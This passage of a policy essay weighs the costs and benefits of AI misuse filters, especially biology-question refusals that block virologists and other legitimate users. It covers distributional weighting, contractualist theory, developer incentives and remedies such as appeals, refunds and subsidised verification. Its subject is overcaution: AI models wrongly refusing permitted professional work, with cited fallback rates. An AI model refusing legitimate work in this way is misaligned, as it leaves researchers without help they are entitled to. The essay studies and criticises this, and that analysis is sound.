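With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited window does barely better. Raising μ to 2.5 and lowering λ to 0.95 increases the one-year success rate to 70%. Extending the window to two years then adds only about two percentage points.

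DNA screening is worth pursuing because it should affect fewer honest people than a filter on every biology question. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out that an order shows both what someone wants and who they are, so a supplier has more information than a chatbot does. Screening could also stop some attackers whichever AI model they used. Once it works well, the filter prevents less additional harm, which weakens the case for blocking researchers' questions.

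Commey suggests reviewing a release decision when comparable foreign models appear, running costs fall sharply, users remove safeguards or promised defences fail to arrive. An AI company could set similar conditions for reviewing a filter when it introduces one. Without such conditions, a restriction can persist because nobody has a reason to revisit it.

Even short restrictions can add up to a permanent burden. If every new model blocks biology questions for its first year, each restriction expires but biologists are always a year behind. Toner also acknowledges that AI may advance too fast for defences to keep up. That could justify a longer delay if the delay works, but a restriction that attackers have already bypassed doesn't give defenders more time.

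### What developers publish

Developers publish some of the numbers the formula needs, but rarely in a usable form.

| Input | What is public | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Counts of banned accounts and some suspected cases | The share of requests that are malicious |
| Share caught | Results of jailbreak tests | How many real malicious requests get through |
| Substitution | Comparisons of what different models can do | Where blocked attackers and honest users go |
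| Harm averted per catch | Outside forecasts of attacks | Evidence of what a blocked user would have done |
| False positives | Average fallback rates and percentage reductions | Rates for each occupation |
| Cost per wrongful block | Benchmark scores with and without filters | The time and work users lose |
| Friction | Data retention rules and document requirements | How many people give up |
| Third parties' losses | Individual complaints | Research delayed and flaws left unfixed |

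Individual cases don't establish a base rate. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* shows that suspected cases exist, but we can't tell from a list of blocked users how many others the filter missed. Independent tests give some indication of how much a block worsens the results users get. On a set of difficult tasks reported by *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those its filters sent to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may not have been equally hard.

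Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks is also hard to interpret without a miss rate. A more accurate classifier would reduce fallbacks, but so would the old classifier with a looser threshold, which would let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic checked for this but hasn't published the miss rates from before and after the change.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Anderljung and Hazell compare defences against misuse to speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are. An overall miss rate would reveal much less than a list of the requests that get through. A developer that considers even the rate too sensitive to publish could show it only to outside auditors. False positive rates for nurses, virologists and programmers would help an attacker very little, so the case for keeping them secret is much weaker.

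## Whether it should matter who pays

Suppose a country of 100 million people requires a filter that makes AI models refuse questions about viruses. The filter cuts each person's chance of dying in an attack by one in five million a year, so it prevents 20 deaths a year on average. If a life is worth $10 million, each person gains $2 of safety a year, or $200 million across the country. But the country's 10,000 virologists can no longer use AI for much of their work, and each loses $8,000 a year, or $80 million between them. On these invented figures, the filter passes the break-even formula, which counts a lost dollar the same no matter who loses it. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether passing is enough to justify the filter.

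### Adding up gains and losses

On the simplest view, the country should have the filter because the gains exceed the losses by $120 million. The usual justification is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Here, everyone could pay 80 cents a year to give each virologist $8,000 and still be $1.20 better off.

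Supporters of the test sometimes argue that losses even out over many policies. This is plausible for card authentication, which takes a little time from nearly all shoppers and protects nearly all of them. But the virologists' losses wouldn't even out. A hundred other measures, each worth $2 a year to them, would make up only $200 of the $8,000, and the filter on the next model would burden them again.

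Another argument for disregarding who bears the burden is that the tax system can address fairness instead. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, imagine that high earners pay 30% income tax and that an inefficient legal rule shifts another 1% of their income to the poor. The government could drop the rule and raise the tax to 31%. High earners would keep as much of each extra dollar as before, so they would work just as hard, but the country would avoid the rule's waste.

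In a longer example, an efficient rule leaves everyone with accident costs of $1,000 a year. A redistributive rule makes the poorest people $500 better off and the richest $1,000 worse off, but it leads the rich to take too much care and the poor too little. If incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, the average cost rises by $250. Keeping the efficient rule and making the income tax steeper could leave everyone with as much money as under the redistributive rule, and the government would have $250 per person left over.

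This is a good argument against, say, loosening a filter for poor users and tightening it for rich ones. But it helps the virologists very little, because a virologist and an accountant who both earn $80,000 pay the same income tax, even though the filter burdens only the virologist. Kaplow and Shavell say they are discussing the overall distribution of income, not payments that people deserve, and they accept that a few people might lose in practice. Their efficient rule also makes people pay for the harm they cause, so their argument doesn't excuse a developer from paying for its mistakes.

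AI filters also affect people in many countries, and no tax system covers both an American whom a filter protects and a Brazilian researcher whom it blocks. In other cases the defence is part of the welfare system. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, points out that the US Congress often relies on agencies to fill in the details of its transfer programmes. Jharkhand's fingerprint check was such a detail. The families who lost their rations could hardly expect compensation from the welfare system that had turned them away.

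Money may also be the wrong compensation. A student falsely accused of cheating mainly needs the university to withdraw the finding. Orion Newby, the Adelphi student, waited nearly 15 months for that, and it did not help him that everyone else at the university could in theory have compensated him.

### Giving more weight to poorer people's losses

Adding up losses in dollars tends to give rich people's losses more weight. Analysts often value working time at the worker's pay, so an hour wasted on an identity check is counted as a $60 loss for a lawyer who earns $60 an hour, but a $15 loss for a cleaner who earns $15.

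Distributional weights adjust for this, on the ground that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less. The usual formula is

weight = (median income of the population / median income of the group)^ε,

where ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If ε is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to judging policies, sets ε at 1.3 and adjusts incomes for the size and make-up of households. If the lawyer has the median income and the cleaner a quarter of it, the cleaner's weight is 4^1.3, or about 6.1. The cleaner's hour then counts as about $91, half as much again as the lawyer's.

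The table applies the formula to the filter for professions with different incomes. The protected public has the median income, so its gain stays at $200 million. The last column uses 1.4, the figure in 2023 US guidance.

| Income of the excluded profession | Weight (ε = 1.3) | Weighted loss (ε = 1.3) | Weighted loss (ε = 1.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the median | 0.41 | $32 million | $30 million |
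| The median | 1 | $80 million | $80 million |
| Half the median | 2.46 | $197 million | $211 million |

If virologists earn twice the median income, weighting by income further strengthens the case for excluding them. If they earn half the median, the filter passes with the British figure and fails with the American one.

Weights also do little for people who bear a large loss alone. Taking $8,000 from one person counts the same as taking $2 from each of 4,000 people with the same income. A more exact calculation would increase the weight as the loss made the person poorer, but an $8,000 loss to someone on the median income, say $40,000, would still count as only about $9,200.

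### What official guidance recommends

British officials who use weights must show the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones. They don't have to weight every proposal, but if one is meant to redistribute or has highly significant effects on different groups, they should estimate how it changes each group's welfare.

HM Treasury also suggests handling benefits that nobody can price by asking how large they would have to be to change the decision. The same method works for costs. The filter has a net gain of $120 million, so unpriced harms, such as lost privacy or the insult of being treated as a suspect, would have to exceed $12,000 a year per virologist to reverse the result.

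In the United States, the main guidance on regulatory analysis is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version counts every dollar equally and treats distribution separately. Distribution is still part of the decision, because under a 1993 executive order quoted in Dudley (2023), agencies should maximise net benefits, including "distributive impacts; and equity".

The 2023 version let agencies use weights, although not for reductions in the risk of death. It left them to decide whether to analyse distribution at all, but gave useful advice on how to do it. It listed occupation among the groups that might matter. OMB also warned that broad groups can hide an effect. If a rule affects only the poorest tenth of people, averaging over the poorest quarter makes the effect look smaller. The average fallback rate for Fable 5 hid the burden on drug researchers in the same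 way.

In *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, an executive order of 31 January 2025, President Trump told OMB to revoke that version and bring back the 2003 one. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) argues for more analysis of who finally bears a regulation's costs but is sceptical of weights. He objects that a weighted total mixes efficiency with fairness and rests on comparisons between people for which there is little evidence. He would show the unweighted result first and leave the weighing to decision-makers and the political process. In the virologists' case, officials would see a net gain of $120 million and a loss of $8,000 for each of 10,000 people. If they were given only the weighted total, they might see a net gain of $168 million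 without learning that one profession bears the entire burden.

Any method needs to account for who finally bears the costs. The UK Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits in one market pass into others. For example, a faster bus to a poor district may raise rents there and so pass some of the benefit to landlords. If the filter slows vaccine development, some of the burden passes from virologists to patients, whose incomes may be much lower.

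Both countries' guidance also gives priority to their own residents. The Green Book normally counts only people who live in the UK, and under the 2003 circular, US agencies should report effects abroad separately. The main total in an American analysis of a filter used worldwide could therefore exclude most of the people the filter blocks.

### Limiting what one person has to bear

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, explains why it seems unfair to take so much from each virologist to give everyone else $2 of safety, which weights don't explain. Under contractualism, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that people can object only on their own behalf and can't add their objections together. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative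 would burden someone else much more. It would therefore be wrong to kill one person to spare ten million people slight discomfort.

The theory is harder to apply to risks, and contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections. Some compare them before anyone knows who will be harmed. Each virologist is sure to lose $8,000 with the filter, while nobody else would lose safety worth more than $2 without it. On this view, the virologists have the stronger objection, so the country shouldn't have the filter.

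Others look at how things are likely to turn out. Without the filter, about 20 people a year will die, and each would have a far stronger objection than any virologist. This version therefore requires the country to have the filter.

That answer changes if the 20 deaths are an average over rare disasters, such as a one in 5,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if it will almost certainly happen to at least one person. In most years this attack would kill nobody, so even the second version might discount the objection, though its supporters disagree about how. If they multiply the $10 million value of a life by the one in 5,000 chance that anyone dies, the objection is worth $2,000, less than a virologist's loss. The theory would then reject the filter because the deaths would come all at once. That is hard to accept when the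 filter is meant to prevent pandemics.

Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the version of contractualism that looks at people's prospects in advance. Endörfer notes that Frick's vaccination examples can be split into identical gambles, one for each person. An AI-text detector might be similar if its mistakes were random and every student gained more from honest grades than they lost from the small risk of a false accusation. If it flagged second-language writers more often, those writers would face a worse gamble than everyone else. The virologists face no gamble, because they know in advance that they will lose.

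The main objection is that these limits forbid too much. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that they "would rule out all action" if they applied to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk. The version that assesses policies in advance would let a single virologist who lost $10 a year block a filter that gave 100 million people $2 of safety each. The other version would forbid air travel, because falling parts will eventually injure someone on the ground who never flies.

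Endörfer would allow many of these activities but compensate the people they harm. In one of his examples, debris from a plane injures an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel and had a one in a million chance of being hurt this way. Endörfer argues that contractualists who look only at risks in advance would discount the injury by how unlikely it was, and so could justify paying the farmer only a tiny amount, which he calls callous.

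AI companies face a similar choice when they close accounts. Suppose one honest user in 1,000 is wrongly banned and loses $5,000 as a result. The company could take $5 off everyone's subscription to compensate for the risk, or pay $5,000 to each person it wrongly bans. It would spend the same amount either way, but the discount would leave each wrongly banned user $4,995 short.

The strength of an objection also depends on what the person had before. A virologist who never gets a new model can work as before, although perhaps at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. A falsely accused student or a family that loses its rations is worse off than if the defence had never existed. The student and the family have a stronger claim to compensation than someone who misses out on an improvement, even if the losses are equal in dollars.

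A limit on how much any one person should bear is therefore not a convincing reason to reject a defence, especially one against catastrophe. It is a better reason to reduce large individual losses or compensate people for them, even when the defence is beneficial overall.

### When a developer blocks too much or too little

A developer choosing how strict to make a filter bears only part of the costs on either side. It loses money when annoyed customers leave, and it may face lawsuits or bad publicity when someone misuses its model. Suppose a stricter filter averts harm A and adds burden B. Society gains if A is greater than B. If the developer bears a share m of the harm from misuse and a share u of the burden on users, it gains if

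m × A > u × B.

When the developer's share of the harm from misuse (m) is greater than its share of the burden on users (u), it tends to block too much. Suppose a stricter filter would avert $1 million of harm and burden users by $3 million. A developer that bears half of the harm and a tenth of the burden saves $500,000 and loses $300,000, so it tightens the filter even though society loses a net $2 million.

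When a developer bears a larger share of the burden on users (u) than of the harm from misuse (m), it tends to block too little. If a stricter filter would prevent $3 million of harm and impose $1 million of costs on users, society would gain $2 million. But a developer that bears 5% of the harm and 40% of the burden would save $150,000 and lose $400,000, so it leaves the filter as it is.

Competition raises u. If users can easily switch to a rival, a wrongful block may cost a user $1 of annoyance and the developer $50 of profit, which makes u far greater than 1. Users with no good alternative lose more from a block but keep paying, so the developer loses almost nothing. Developers therefore have the least commercial reason to fix the blocks that hurt users most.

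The value of m depends on the kind of misuse. If a chatbot repeats dangerous instructions that are already easy to find, the bad publicity may hurt its developer more than the instructions hurt the public. For a catastrophe, m could be tiny. A company worth $500 billion could pay at most 5% of the cost of a $10 trillion pandemic, even if a court could trace the attack to its model. OMB's 2023 guidance gave limited liability as an example of a rule that encourages excessive risks.

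This suggests that developers will be too strict about embarrassing but minor misuse and too lax about rare catastrophes. Anthropic's broad biology filters seem to be a counterexample, but a company may care about safety for its own sake or fear that the government will withdraw its model, as happened in June 2026. There seem to be no published estimates of u or m for any AI developer, so these predictions remain untested.

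### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies compensate people after a mistake, and others make mistakes rarer or shorter.

| Remedy | Who pays at first | Where it works best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Developer | Large losses that someone can prove | A lawsuit costs more than most wrongful blocks |
| Appeals with deadlines | Developer, and users who spend time appealing | Mistakes about a particular person | Many people never appeal |
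| Refunds | Developer | Services that users paid for and didn't get | The price may be far below the loss |
| Subsidised verification | Developer or taxpayers | Dual-use work | Users lose privacy, and some attackers may pass |
| Published error rates by group | Developer | Mistakes that mostly affect one group | Nobody gets compensation |
| Expiry dates | Developer | Restrictions that may become unnecessary | A useful restriction may lapse |

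Developers have to be liable both for wrongly blocking legitimate users and for failing to stop misuse. If they had to pay only for wrongful blocks, they would block too little. The amount they pay also matters. Kaplow and Shavell note that people take too much care when they expect to pay more than the harm they cause, and too little when they expect to pay less. Card-payment rules follow a similar logic when they put the loss on a provider that skips authentication. Because a developer couldn't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, governments need to set safety requirements in advance or make developers buy insurance.

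Customers may end up paying for liability and refunds. Kaplow and Shavell observe that prices generally adjust when the law puts a cost on one side of a contract. Suppose a service has a million subscribers, wrongly blocks 1% of them each year and pays each person it wrongly blocks $200. The payments come to $2 a year per subscriber, which the service can add to its price. The arrangement then works like insurance, with all subscribers paying a little so that none bears a large loss alone.

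Automatic refunds could also let attackers probe a filter for free, which is why Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests. A developer could avoid this problem by refunding blocked requests only after a successful appeal, or only for customers whose identity it has checked.

A deadline for appeals is most valuable to people who lose money every day they are without access. If a security tester loses $50 a day, a decision in five days instead of 30 saves the tester $1,250. The rules must also say what happens if the developer misses the deadline. If a spam filter closed the account, the developer could restore it. If the appeal is about help with pathogens, the developer could pay the applicant for the delay and pass the case to a more senior reviewer. The person who made the first decision shouldn't hear the appeal, as happened in Newby's case.

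For the virologists, subsidised verification would probably do the most good. Suppose the government spends $500 on checking each of them, or $5 million in total, and those who pass regain 90% of what they had lost. The average loss falls from $8,000 to $800, and the total falls from $80 million to $8 million. If a few attackers get through and reduce protection by 5%, the public loses $10 million of safety. The net gain is then $177 million instead of $120 million. Paying the virologists $80 million in compensation would have left the net gain at $120 million, because a payment only moves the loss to someone else.

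Taxpayers have a reason to fund these checks, since the public gets most of the protection. In the example, the checks would cost each person five cents a year. The money should also cover manual review for people without standard documents. Otherwise, verification could mainly protect established professionals from new competitors. OMB described this danger in 2023 for licences meant to improve safety.

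Published error rates would show whether a filter burdened one group more than others, but small samples can mislead. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of requests, a test of 200 harmless requests from one profession could easily find from zero to five mistakes. A test of 5,000 would usually find between 36 and 64, which is enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

An expiry date makes the developer justify keeping a restriction, so the people it burdens don't have to campaign to end it. Expiry dates suit spam limits and temporary safety margins, where a mistaken lapse would do little damage before someone noticed. A filter on dangerous pathogen questions shouldn't end just because its developer missed a date. A missed date could instead trigger an outside review, and the developer would pay for verification until the review is finished.
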